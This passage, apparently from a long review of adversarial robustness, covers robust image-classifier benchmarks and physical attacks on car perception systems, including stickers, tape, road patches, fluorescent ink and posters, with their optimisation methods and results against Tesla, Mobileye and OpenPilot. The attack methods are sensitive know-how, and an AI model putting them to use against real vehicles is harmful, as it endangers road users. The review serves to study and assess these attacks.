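| 2023 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 75.28% |

The share of pictures that an attacker can spoil has fallen steadily from 54% to 25%, a kind of progress that the broken defences never delivered. About two-thirds of the drop had come by 2020.

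### How solid is the record?

The record rose twice in 2024, and the second rise, from 73.71% to 75.28%, deserves some suspicion. Amini and colleagues added a filter at many points inside a network that Bartoldson and colleagues had already trained. If an internal value is close to its average over the training pictures, the filter replaces it with that average. The idea is that small variations around the average help the network little in predicting the label, but an attacker can exploit them. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.68% to 93.63%.

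The filter is flat around the average, so the gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues say that their method masks the gradient, which led the designers of many earlier defences to think they worked when they didn't. To check for this, they tried the random-search attack, which uses no gradient, and the filter still helped on a ResNet-18. They then designed an adaptive attack that avoids changes the filter would block. It lowered the filtered network's accuracy only from 53.9% to 53.6%, still above the 51.6% of the network without the filter.

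These checks are encouraging, but they were run on a small network, and the adaptive attack did not use the smooth approximation that got Athalye and colleagues past similar flat steps. Nobody appears to have published an independent adaptive attack on the record-holder itself. Until someone does, 73.71% is the safer figure for what adversarial training has achieved.

Two papers from 2026 report higher numbers, but neither used the standard test. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the last stage of the network of Bartoldson and colleagues with one that compares each picture's features with typical features of each class. This raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. The new stage also obscures the gradient, so Wang rightly tested it with a specially designed attack, but the 2020 review showed that designers' own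 adaptive attacks often miss weaknesses.

The other claim is more surprising because it involves no adversarial training. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, built a network from units that behave like coupled oscillators and pull one another back into step. The network starts from random states, so they tested it with a version of AutoAttack for randomised models and measured a robust accuracy of 76.63%. A transfer attack from a different network lowered this to 70.59%. When a transfer attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, the white-box test is unreliable, so the first figure is too high, and Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may lower robust accuracy further. The result is also fragile, since robust accuracy dropped to 0.03% when they changed the oscillators from two dimensions to four.

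The best score on the standard test is still 75.28%, set more than two years ago. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have moved on to language models.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

A robust model also has to work when nobody is attacking it, but papers on robustness rarely compare robust models with the best ordinary ones. Bunzel made that comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. The leaderboard has four tracks, which differ in the pictures they use and how much an attacker may change them. Two tracks use CIFAR-10. A third uses CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size but 100 classes, and the fourth uses ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. One of the two CIFAR-10 tracks limits the overall size of the change instead of the change to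 each value.

| Track | Models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Best ordinary model | Average gap to best ordinary model | Average gap to ordinary model of similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, overall size 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 99.5% | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
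| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The last column is the fairer measure of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because robust models often use designs that were never the best at ordinary classification. It is also less exact, since for about half the models Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of the same design and used the figure for a related one. In both columns, the loss is by far the largest on CIFAR-100.

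These gaps are easier to judge as counts of errors. Out of 1,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, the record-holder (93.6% accurate on unaltered pictures, 75.28% under attack) gets about 64 wrong, and the best ordinary model gets about 5 wrong. If an attacker alters all 1,000, the record-holder gets about 247 wrong, while an ordinary model would typically get nearly all of them wrong. Choosing the record-holder therefore means accepting about 59 more errors in normal use to avoid about 750 under attack.

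If every error did equal harm, that would be worth it only when attackers altered more than about 7% of the pictures. A car is very unlikely to encounter altered signs that often. But some errors do more harm than others, and an attacker would choose the moment when a wrong label is most dangerous.

Robust training now sacrifices less clean accuracy than it used to. The robust CIFAR-10 models published in 2018 had an average clean accuracy of 87%, and those from 2024 averaged 91%. On ImageNet, the average rose from 63% in 2019 to 77% in 2024. Combining a robust network with an ordinary one has narrowed the gap with the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model to 4.3 points. Whether any method could close the gap completely is a separate, theoretical question.

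### How far more computing could go

If larger networks and more pictures brought robust accuracy this far, perhaps more of both would finish the job. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training more than 200 combinations of network and dataset. The networks had between 6 million and 316 million settings, and the datasets had between 5 million and 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the results:

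$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

*L* is the loss on new pictures, *N* the number of settings in the network and *D* the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the dataset grows, and *E* is the loss that remains however large both become. *B* and *E* depend on how closely the synthetic pictures resemble real ones. The formula predicted the results for two datasets that the researchers had left out when fitting it.

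It corresponds to a maximum accuracy of about 90%, even with unlimited computing and perfect synthetic pictures. Getting close to that maximum would take around 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the record model needed. On 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024, that would take about 3,000 years.

This suggests that bigger computers will not solve the problem. It is weaker evidence against better methods, because the formula describes only one family of networks and one way of training them. The internal filter of Amini and colleagues, if its gain is real, added 1.6 points with almost no extra computing. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that further progress needs more efficient training and better network designs.

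### Comparing the networks with people

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the ceiling was 90% rather than 100% because some of the attacked pictures no longer showed what their labels said. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network, and they got many of them wrong too. If people would have got all the other 7,371 pictures right, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

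The team judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because the attack had changed what they seemed to show. Some had become unclear, but 39% of the invalid pictures led most viewers to the same wrong answer as the network. On a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a change of 8 brightness levels is apparently enough to make a blurry horse look like something else. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

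This is one of the better arguments for optimism. An attack that really changes the object isn't an adversarial example, so the usual score understates how well the defence works. The evidence is thin, though. All three viewers were on the research team, and nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 pictures. The attacker also designed the changes to fool the network, so the 90% figure doesn't show how well people would do against an attack aimed at them.

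A larger experiment suggests that robust networks still don't classify pictures the way people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures that two of four top robust ImageNet models confidently labelled differently. For example, one model might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

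The four models matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other viewers matched those choices 85% to 87% of the time. The models' average had to be 50%, the same as guessing, because each picture sets two models against each other and a person can agree with only one. Their similar scores show that none of the four was clearly more humanlike than the others.

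The fairer comparison is with 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were strange and chosen to be difficult, and they were not small changes to ordinary photographs. But the results show that a model can resist every attack in the standard test reasonably well and still draw the line between a lion and a race car in a different place than a person would. An attacker who isn't limited to changes of 8 brightness levels can exploit that difference.

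### From CIFAR-10 to a street

The scores also depend heavily on the budget. Amini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to resist changes of up to 8 levels, and its accuracy was 49% at that limit but 12% with changes of up to 16 levels. Changing how the budget is measured has a similar effect. Across ten models, *Auto-ART* reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points when the attacker can choose between several measures of size. A sticker on a sign exceeds all of these limits.

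Larger and more varied pictures are also harder to defend. The best robust accuracy is 45% on CIFAR-100 and 62% on ImageNet, where attackers may change each picture only half as much as on CIFAR-10. A car's cameras produce much larger pictures than any of these.

A car also needs a detector, which has to find objects before labelling them. Every model on the leaderboard receives a picture of one main object and only has to pick a label from a fixed list, whereas a stop sign 60 metres from a car may cover only a small patch of the frame. Because a detector has to find objects, an attacker can hide them or make false ones appear, as well as change labels. Engineers can train a detector on attacked pictures much as they would a classifier, but they have to decide which of these errors the training attack should aim for, and they can't tell from a high CIFAR-10 score how well the detector will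 resist the others.

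## The view that stickers, tape and paint can endanger cars

People who think cars are at risk say that an attacker can fool one by altering a sign or the road surface, even though someone on the street can't change individual pixels the way attackers in the leaderboard tests can. The boldest version of the claim is that a few dollars' worth of tape, paint or printed paper can make a car misread the road, that passers-by will take the change for graffiti or wear, and that the attacker never needs access to the car.

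### From the printer to the camera

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists several things that can spoil an attack outside the computer. The distance and angle change as the car approaches. Light, weather and dirt on the lens also change the picture. Many digital attacks alter the background as well as the object, but an attacker can't control what a camera sees behind a road sign. Printers can't make every colour, and they reproduce the rest imperfectly. A change too faint for people to see may also be too faint for the camera to record.

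Distance is the easiest of these to put into numbers. In a simple camera, an object's width in the picture is

$$w=\frac{F\times W}{D}$$

where *F* is the focal length measured in pixels, *W* the object's real width and *D* its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 75 cm wide is 1,000 × 0.75 / 30 = 25 pixels wide at 30 metres. A 10 cm sticker on it is about 3 pixels wide.

| Distance | 75 cm sign | 10 cm sticker |
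|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 12.5 pixels | 1.7 pixels |
| 30 m | 25 pixels | 3.3 pixels |
| 10 m | 75 pixels | 10 pixels |

At 30 metres each pixel covers 3 cm of the sign, so the camera blends any finer detail into one average colour. That would erase most of a typical digital attack, which brightens some pixels and darkens their neighbours by a few levels. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that physical changes usually have to be much larger than digital ones to survive the camera and the changing light. Physical attackers therefore need bold shapes with strong contrast.

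### One pattern for many views

To find a pattern that survives all this, the attacker optimises for the average over many pictures instead of for a single one. Eykholt and colleagues used photographs of a sign from different distances and angles, along with computer-made variations in brightness and position. In slightly simplified form, they looked for the change *d* that solves

$$\min_{d}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\ L\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\cdot d)),\,t\big)+\lambda\,\|M\cdot d\|+P(d)$$

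*x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the views of the sign, and *t* is the wrong label the attacker wants, such as "speed limit 45". *L* is the loss for that label. The mask *M* is 1 where the sticker goes and 0 everywhere else, which keeps the change on the sticker. *T*ᵢ turns and shrinks the pattern to match view *i*. The middle term keeps the change small, and λ sets that term's weight.

A coarse pattern that works fairly well from most places has a better average success rate across viewpoints than one that works perfectly from 10 metres and fails everywhere else. Researchers call optimising for this average "expectation over transformation", and several later attacks use some version of it.

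The last term, *P*(*d*), is the penalty for colours that a printer can't produce:

$$P(d)=\sum_{c}\ \prod_{p}\,|c-p|$$

The sum runs over the colours *c* in the pattern, and the product runs over the colours *p* that the printer can make. If a colour in the pattern exactly matches a printable one, one factor is zero and that colour adds no penalty. Suppose a printer could make only black (0) and white (1). The penalty would be 0 × 1 = 0 for a black area, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for a light grey of 0.9, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a middle grey. The penalty therefore steers the search towards colours that the printer can reproduce accurately.

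### Altered stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues tried this with white-box attacks on two sign classifiers they had built themselves. The first classifier knew 17 kinds of American sign and was 91% accurate. When they put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, it labelled the sign "speed limit 45" in all 15 test photographs, taken from 1.5 to 12 metres away. They then filmed the sign with a smartphone while driving towards it at up to 32 km/h, and the classifier gave the same label in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. The second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, misclassified the stop sign in 87.5% of the drive-by frames. Stickers that imitated graffiti lettering were less effective, producing the chosen label in only two-thirds of the photographs.

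At these rates, the attack would still succeed against a majority vote over several frames, which the researchers expected a real car to use. But a person had cropped each picture neatly around the sign. With a rougher, partly random crop, the first classifier gave a wrong label about 90% of the time and the attacker's chosen label about 70% of the time.

A car's detector works without that help. In October 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* reported that the first altered signs did not fool two standard detectors. The stickers' designers, who had shared their data for the test, then began trying to fool detectors.

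*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on YOLO v2, a fast detector that divides each frame into 361 cells and proposes five boxes in each. To hide a stop sign, an attacker has to get the probability of "stop sign" below the detection threshold in all 1,805 boxes, wherever the sign is in the frame. The researchers therefore minimized the highest stop-sign probability in any box, and they moved and rotated the sign in their simulated views. They also ran the same videos through a different detector, Faster R-CNN, to test whether the attack transferred.

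| Frames in which the detector missed the stop sign | Poster covering the sign | Two stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

Stickers can fool detectors, but they did much worse outdoors on a model they weren't designed for. The short filming distance also limits what these figures mean for a car. Filming began 30 feet (about 9 metres) from the sign, and a car at 50 km/h covers that in two-thirds of a second. To stop in time, a car would have to detect the sign and start braking well before that point. Eykholt and colleagues found that the attack failed when distance, poor light or a sharp angle left only the sign's shape, colour and lettering visible.

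The researchers also had some early success with an appearing attack. Stickers on an office wall and a cupboard made YOLO v2 detect nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video, from within about 3 metres. The researchers did not test the attack on a complete car, and they called its effect on one an important open question.

### Tape on a speed limit sign

*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes tests by the security company McAfee on two models that people were already driving, a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X. Both cars had Tesla's first generation of driver-assistance hardware, with a camera system and EyeQ3 chip from the supplier Mobileye. More than 40 million vehicles used Mobileye cameras at the time.

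The researchers couldn't see inside Mobileye's model, so they designed stickers against their own classifier, which was connected to a webcam. When they put the stickers on a 35 mph sign, the Tesla read it as 85 mph. They then used fewer and fewer stickers to find out when the attack would stop working, and found that it still worked with a single strip of black tape, about 5 cm long, on the 3.

These cars also had a cruise control that could adopt the speed limit the camera had read, so a misread sign could change the car's speed as well as the number on its display. In a test drive, the car read the taped sign and started to accelerate towards 85 mph. The driver braked well before it got there. The acceleration seemed possible only with the first version of the feature, and only when the driver double-tapped a lever to switch it on. McAfee reports "a high rate of reproducibility" but no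 overall percentage.

McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem in autumn 2019. Both thanked the researchers, but neither planned to fix the cameras already on the road. Mobileye said that newer versions handled such cases, and a 2020 car with the latest camera read the sign correctly, although McAfee's testing of it was very limited. Tesla did not reply to questions from Fortune (2020), which noted that the company had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016. As far as McAfee could tell, the newest Teslas of the time did not read traffic signs at all. Mobileye also said, in a statement printed by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, that autonomous cars would check the camera against other data, such as crowd-sourced maps, rather than rely on sensing alone.

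The tape is the best evidence that an attack can be cheap and look harmless. A passing driver "would almost never notice" it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020). The tape is an unusual adversarial example because it arguably just made the 3 look a little more like an 8. Someone could have found that by trial and error, without a gradient or a substitute model, so the attack is easier to carry out, but perhaps also easier for a maker to fix with better training pictures. McAfee's researchers thought an attacker could feasibly cause harm this way but called their work "highly academic at this time".

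### Stickers and patches on the road

A car with driver assistance uses lane lines to steer continuously, so an attacker may do more damage by altering the road surface than by altering a sign. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how stickers on the road made Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steer a car into the oncoming lane. The car was a Model S 75, according to CyberScoop's *'Small stickers' were enough to trick a Tesla's autopilot*, and its Autopilot computer ran software version 2018.6.1.

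Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* reports that the lab had first concluded that Autopilot's lane recognition had "good robustness". Tesla had presumably trained it on many broken and partly covered lines. Its ability to piece together a lane from scraps of paint seems to have been its weakness, because such a system can also mistake three small stickers for a lane.

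The researchers had complete control of an Autopilot computer, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, and could study the software from inside. A vandal wouldn't have that advantage. An attacker could study the software without access to the victim's car, but may need to take apart another car of the same model.

Tesla replied that the stickers were "not a real-world concern", because a driver can easily override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to. Tesla mentioned fixes for a separate flaw that had let Tencent Keen Security Lab steer the car with a gamepad, but none for the stickers. The lab gave no success rate in its statement. Tesla's software has changed a great deal since 2018, and Ji and colleagues describe its current Full Self-Driving system as end-to-end, so the sticker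 result may not apply to it.

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, set out to answer two objections to the Tencent test. The stickers were on a stretch of road without lane lines, where lane-centring systems aren't designed to work, and Tesla had assumed in its reply that the driver would have time to react. So they tried to push a car out of its lane on a properly marked road in less than 2.5 seconds, which they took as the average time a driver needs to react to a hazard. They targeted OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people can install in ordinary cars.

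Fooling such a system in one frame has almost no effect, because the software limits how quickly the steering can turn. Even if an attack made OpenPilot compute a steering change of 90 degrees, the angle could change by only 1.25 degrees before the next frame. At 72 km/h, that would move the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The attack therefore has to succeed in many consecutive frames, and each success moves the car and changes what the camera records next.

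Sato and colleagues simulated the loop between camera and steering while they optimised the pattern. From each frame they worked out how the car would steer, and from that what the next frame would look like. They couldn't calculate a useful gradient through the steering software, so they used a loss that rewarded bending the detected lane lines to one side. The finished pattern looked like a dirty repair patch in shades of grey. The real lane lines stayed visible and were brighter than anything on the patch.

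The researchers digitally added the patch to recordings of real drives in 80 scenarios. It pushed the car out of its lane in at least 97.5% of them, taking about 0.9 seconds on average. Drivers might not have anticipated the attack. In a survey of 100 people, fewer than a quarter would have taken over the steering before it began, even with the most visible version of the patch.

These patches were much bigger than stickers, at 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long. Shorter patches worked less often, and 12-metre ones succeeded 66% of the time. Sato and colleagues also drew false white lane lines in the same area, as a stronger version of the Tencent attack. The lines worked in 54% of scenarios when the area was 36 metres long, but in only 2.5% when it was 12 metres long. Three small stickers would therefore probably have had little effect on OpenPilot on a well-marked road.

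Nobody drove a car over a printed patch. Instead, the researchers tested the stages separately:

- They printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and put OpenPilot's own camera in front of them. The system wanted to steer 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees that the attack was designed to cause. Without the patch it wanted to steer 0.9 degrees to the right.
- In a driving simulator, OpenPilot version 0.6.6 hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run.
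- They installed OpenPilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry, fed the attack's false lane lines straight into its software and drove at 45 km/h past cardboard boxes beside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs, and in none of ten runs without the attack.

The Camry also had Toyota's own automatic emergency braking, which never came on. Its collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before the impact.

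This is a serious answer to Tesla's argument, since even an attentive driver can't override a swerve that is over before they react. It would be more convincing if one test had included both a full-size printed patch and a moving car. Sato and colleagues wanted to do this but had no private track, and OpenPilot wouldn't switch on below 45 km/h. They also couldn't test other makers' systems, whose code isn't public. OpenPilot has had many releases since version 0.6.6, and the result may not hold for the current one.

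### Ink, generated pictures and borders

Tape and stickers stay visible all day, so anyone can find them, and they affect every car that passes. Yuan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Fluorescent Veil*, used ink that is transparent in ordinary light and glows under an ultraviolet lamp. An attacker could prepare a sign in advance and switch on the lamp for one chosen car. The materials cost less than $100, while the projector in an earlier light-based attack cost at least $1,500.

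The paper's headline success rate is 98.31% in low light. An earlier version, *ITPATCH* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024), shows how much that rate depends on the light and the attacker's aim. The ranges in the table are for two detectors.

| Light on the sign | Appearing attack | Hiding attack |
|---|---|---|
| 200 lux | 98–99% | 88–92% |
| 1,000 lux | 88–95% | 65–69% |
| 3,000 lux | 83–90% | 26–31% |

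Even 3,000 lux is dim for daytime. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day and 18,000 in sunshine, measured in a different set of outdoor tests. The ink is therefore mainly a threat at dusk and at night, at least when an attacker uses it to hide a sign.

The video in the ink tests came from a Tesla Model Y, but Yuan and colleagues analysed it with separate models on a computer, not Tesla's own software. They list the lack of a test on a whole vehicle among their limitations. The car went no faster than 15 km/h, and at that speed the attack's success rate against one detector had already dropped from 91% to 77%. They found that adversarial training did not stop the attack, but none of their adversarially trained models had an accuracy above 51%, so this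 was a poor test of what good robust training can do.

For their own attack, Ma and colleagues used a text-to-image model, an AI system that draws pictures from written descriptions, to make posters that a detector mistakes for a traffic sign. The posters are meant to look like logos or street art to people. An attacker could put one on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without tampering with a real sign.

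At distances of up to 30 metres and in different light, the posters fooled an open-source detector in 83.3% of frames. The imitation stop sign worked much less often at night (47.8%) than in sunshine (85.4%), while the imitation 5 km/h speed limit worked more than 96% of the time in all conditions.

The researchers then drove two production cars from leading brands past the posters, ten times in each scenario, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. The cars showed a false 5 km/h limit or "children crossing" sign in 97% of the runs. The researchers had no access to the cars' models, so this was a transfer attack on real products, as in the McAfee test. Ma and colleagues did not name the brands because they were still disclosing the weakness to the makers. They did not report that either car braked. The only evidence that a poster could stop a car comes from a simulator, where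 one caused an unnecessary emergency stop in all ten runs.

The posters looked less innocent than the idea suggests. In a survey of 121 people, only 41% thought the picture was the kind they might see in daily life, though that was a higher share than for most earlier attacks. Only 21% thought it contained a real stop sign, so most people would not share the car's mistake.

To make their patches less conspicuous, Ji and colleagues confined them to a thin ring along the sign's outline, leaving the number or arrow in the middle clear. On stored pictures, the highest success rates against four sign classifiers ranged from 80% to 92%. For a physical test, they printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. These photos fooled the model the patches were designed for 78.3% of the time and the other three models 43% to 52% of the time.

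The experiment did not involve a vehicle, and the sizes and distances give little reason to expect the attack to work on a road. An A4 page seen from 1.5 metres looks about as large as a 75 cm sign seen from a little over 5 metres. The ring's width is about 4% of the picture's, so it would be 3 cm on a sign of that size. The camera in the earlier example would see it as a line one pixel wide at 30 metres.

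### What happened in real cars

The success rates above are hard to compare because a 90% rate on cropped photographs may matter less than one false reading in a moving car. This table shows how close each test came to a real attack.

| Test | What the researchers altered | Whose software they fooled | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2017 and 2018 | Full-size stop signs | Research models | No car's software tested |
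| Tencent Keen Security Lab, 2019 | A road surface | Tesla's | Steered into the oncoming lane |
| McAfee, 2020 | A speed limit sign | Mobileye's, in two Teslas | Began to speed up |
| Sato and colleagues, 2020 | A model road at 1:12 scale | OpenPilot | Hit boxes, after the researchers injected the attack |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2024 and 2025 | Full-size signs | Research models | Only recorded the video |
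| Ma and colleagues, 2025 | Full-size posters | Two unnamed production systems | Displayed a false sign |
| Ji and colleagues, 2025 | Signs printed on A4 paper | Research models | No car involved |

The evidence best supports the part of the claim about access. In all three tests that fooled a production car with a real object, the researchers changed only what was outside the car, and in two of them they had never seen the model's internal settings. Low cost is also well supported, although a road patch 24 metres long takes far more work than a strip of tape. Only some of the changes looked harmless. The tape and the three lane stickers were easy to overlook, but many people would have noticed Ma and colleagues' posters.

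There is less evidence of danger. Only the Tencent and McAfee tests used a real object to change how a production car moved, and both involved driver-assistance systems, which drivers were supposed to supervise. Both systems are also old. The tape did not work on Mobileye's newer camera in the one limited test, and Tesla has moved to a different design.

But a better new camera doesn't protect the cars already on the road. When McAfee published its findings, it expected the latest Mobileye camera to take quite some time to become common, and it knew of no plan to fix the old one. Cars often stay in use for more than ten years, so a strip of tape that fooled a 2016 Tesla in 2020 may still fool some of those cars today.

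## The view that a whole car resists what fools one model

Most of the tests so far counted the frames in which a model was wrong. People who think cars are hard to fool reply that this count can be high without changing what the car does. A car's camera captures a sign in many frames as the car approaches, and the software that processes the detector's output can keep track of the sign even if the detector misses it in many of them.

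### The argument over moving cameras

Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017) that an altered sign fools a detector only from a narrow range of distances, which a moving car soon leaves. If the detector is right in most of the other frames, a simple majority vote will give the right answer.

They altered 100 pictures of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints. From half a metre, the detector YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by the most effective attack. From 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones. The attack seemed to have little effect at that distance, but YOLO was already missing 72% of the unaltered signs, so there were few detections left for the attack to prevent.

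Lu and colleagues also stuck altered prints onto a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO mistook the sign for a sports ball in two frames, but otherwise detected the altered prints about as well as the unaltered ones.

They had computed each alteration for a single picture, and asked whether anyone could make one that worked from most viewpoints. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact". Eykholt and colleagues published the first stop-sign stickers the same month. The stickers seemed to work from most viewpoints, but they fooled only classifiers.

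In October, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* gave two reasons why a classifier is easier to fool than a detector. The stickers' designers had cropped each picture to the sign and resized it, which removes most of the effect of distance. A detector also has to draw its own box around the sign, and the box is rarely exact, so the pattern's position within it varies slightly each time. The paper concluded that there was no evidence yet that a physical object could fool a detector.

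Two months later, both sides had fooled a detector with an altered stop sign. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) described stickers that stopped YOLO from detecting a stop sign until the camera was close to it, which they thought would probably be too late to brake. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), Lu, Sibai and Fabry, three of the four sceptics, printed a stop sign that fooled the detector Faster R-CNN. In front of trees, the detector found the brighter version of this sign in 1 of 35 frames and a smaller, ordinary sign in 29 of 35. In front of open sky, it found the altered sign in 22 of the 24 frames taken from nearby. The pattern drastically changed the whole sign, and the attack rarely worked when the researchers confined the changes to a small area, like a sticker.

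Objects that fool a detector in most frames do exist, though sceptics had suggested they might not. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues used stickers to hide a stop sign from YOLO v2 in most outdoor frames, so a majority vote across those frames would also have missed the sign. But nobody had shown that a car would drive past it.

### From missed frames to missed stops

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested this view with a simulated car. They put full-size altered signs beside a real road, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance. They then ran a driving simulator that randomly deleted the stop sign from the detector's output, as often as the detector had missed it at that distance on the real road. The simulated car had a tracker, planning software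 from Baidu's Apollo system and speed control from OpenPilot.

The most successful attack made its detector miss the sign 71.2% of the time, averaged over all distances. But none of the five attacks tested made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

The table shows why, using two of the detectors. The attack on YOLO v2 used the stickers designed by Eykholt and colleagues, and the attack on YOLO v3 is from 2019.

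| Distance | YOLO v2 finds unaltered sign | YOLO v2 finds altered sign | YOLO v3 finds unaltered sign | YOLO v3 finds altered sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 100% | 90.4% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 80.1% | 38.2% |

At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop, so an attack has to keep the sign hidden until the car is closer than that. The attack on YOLO v3 worked best beyond 20 metres, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector found the sign in 90.4% of frames. With Apollo's settings, the tracker drops an object only after the detector misses it in six consecutive frames. If misses are independent, the chance that any given six frames are all misses is less than one in a million.

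The 71.2% figure is for YOLO v2, and it overstates the stickers' effect. The detector can't recognise even an ordinary stop sign from more than 20 metres away. Over the same distances, it missed the unaltered sign about 66% of the time on average, so the stickers added only about 5 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for how a car approaches a sign. Earlier attackers had optimised their patterns for a range of image sizes, giving each size equal weight. But the sign doesn't appear at each size equally often. With the camera in the earlier example, a 75 cm sign grows by 12.5 pixels as the car drives from 60 to 30 metres away, and by another 50 pixels from 30 to 10 metres. Equal weighting therefore gives the second stretch four times as much weight, although the car spends less time there. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign is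 about *w* pixels wide is proportional to 1/*w*². The researchers used that weighting and ignored distances at which the car could no longer stop or could not yet detect the sign.

The redesigned signs made the car cross the line in about 70% of runs. Those designed for YOLO v5 worked more often at higher speeds, succeeding in 10% of runs at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. A faster car has to detect the sign from further away, where the sign is easier to hide.

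So the original attacks failed partly because nobody had designed them to stop a car from braking in time. Their failure also depended on the car's settings. When the researchers made the car brake more gently at 35 mph, one of the original attacks succeeded in 20% of runs with one tracker's settings and 50% with another's.

Pedestrians were less well protected than stop signs. A printed T-shirt from an earlier study, which hides its wearer from a detector, led to a collision in 47% of simulated runs, and in 82% after the redesign.

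All of these were white-box attacks, and no real car drove towards the signs. The simulator also deleted detections independently of one another. Real misses tend to come in runs because neighbouring frames look alike, and a tracker drops a sign after a long run of misses. The simulation may therefore have made the original attacks look weaker than they are.

### Hiding signs from four production cars

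*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead author, did use real cars. The researchers borrowed or rented four recent cars with cameras that read traffic signs. They agreed with the makers not to say which four, but all are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

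The researchers tried three published hiding attacks, including the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues. The code wasn't public, so they rebuilt the attacks from the papers with advice from the designers. They computed each attack on two substitute detectors, which gave six patterns for a stop sign and six for a 25 mph sign. One car read only stop signs, two read only speed limits and one read both. That made five sign-reading functions to attack with six patterns each, or 30 combinations.

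The researchers drove each car towards each sign three times on the roof of a parking structure, in sunshine. They judged success by what the car displayed to its driver rather than by the number of misclassified frames, because the cars displayed a new speed limit only as they passed the sign. A hiding attack succeeded if the display didn't show the sign when the driver needed it.

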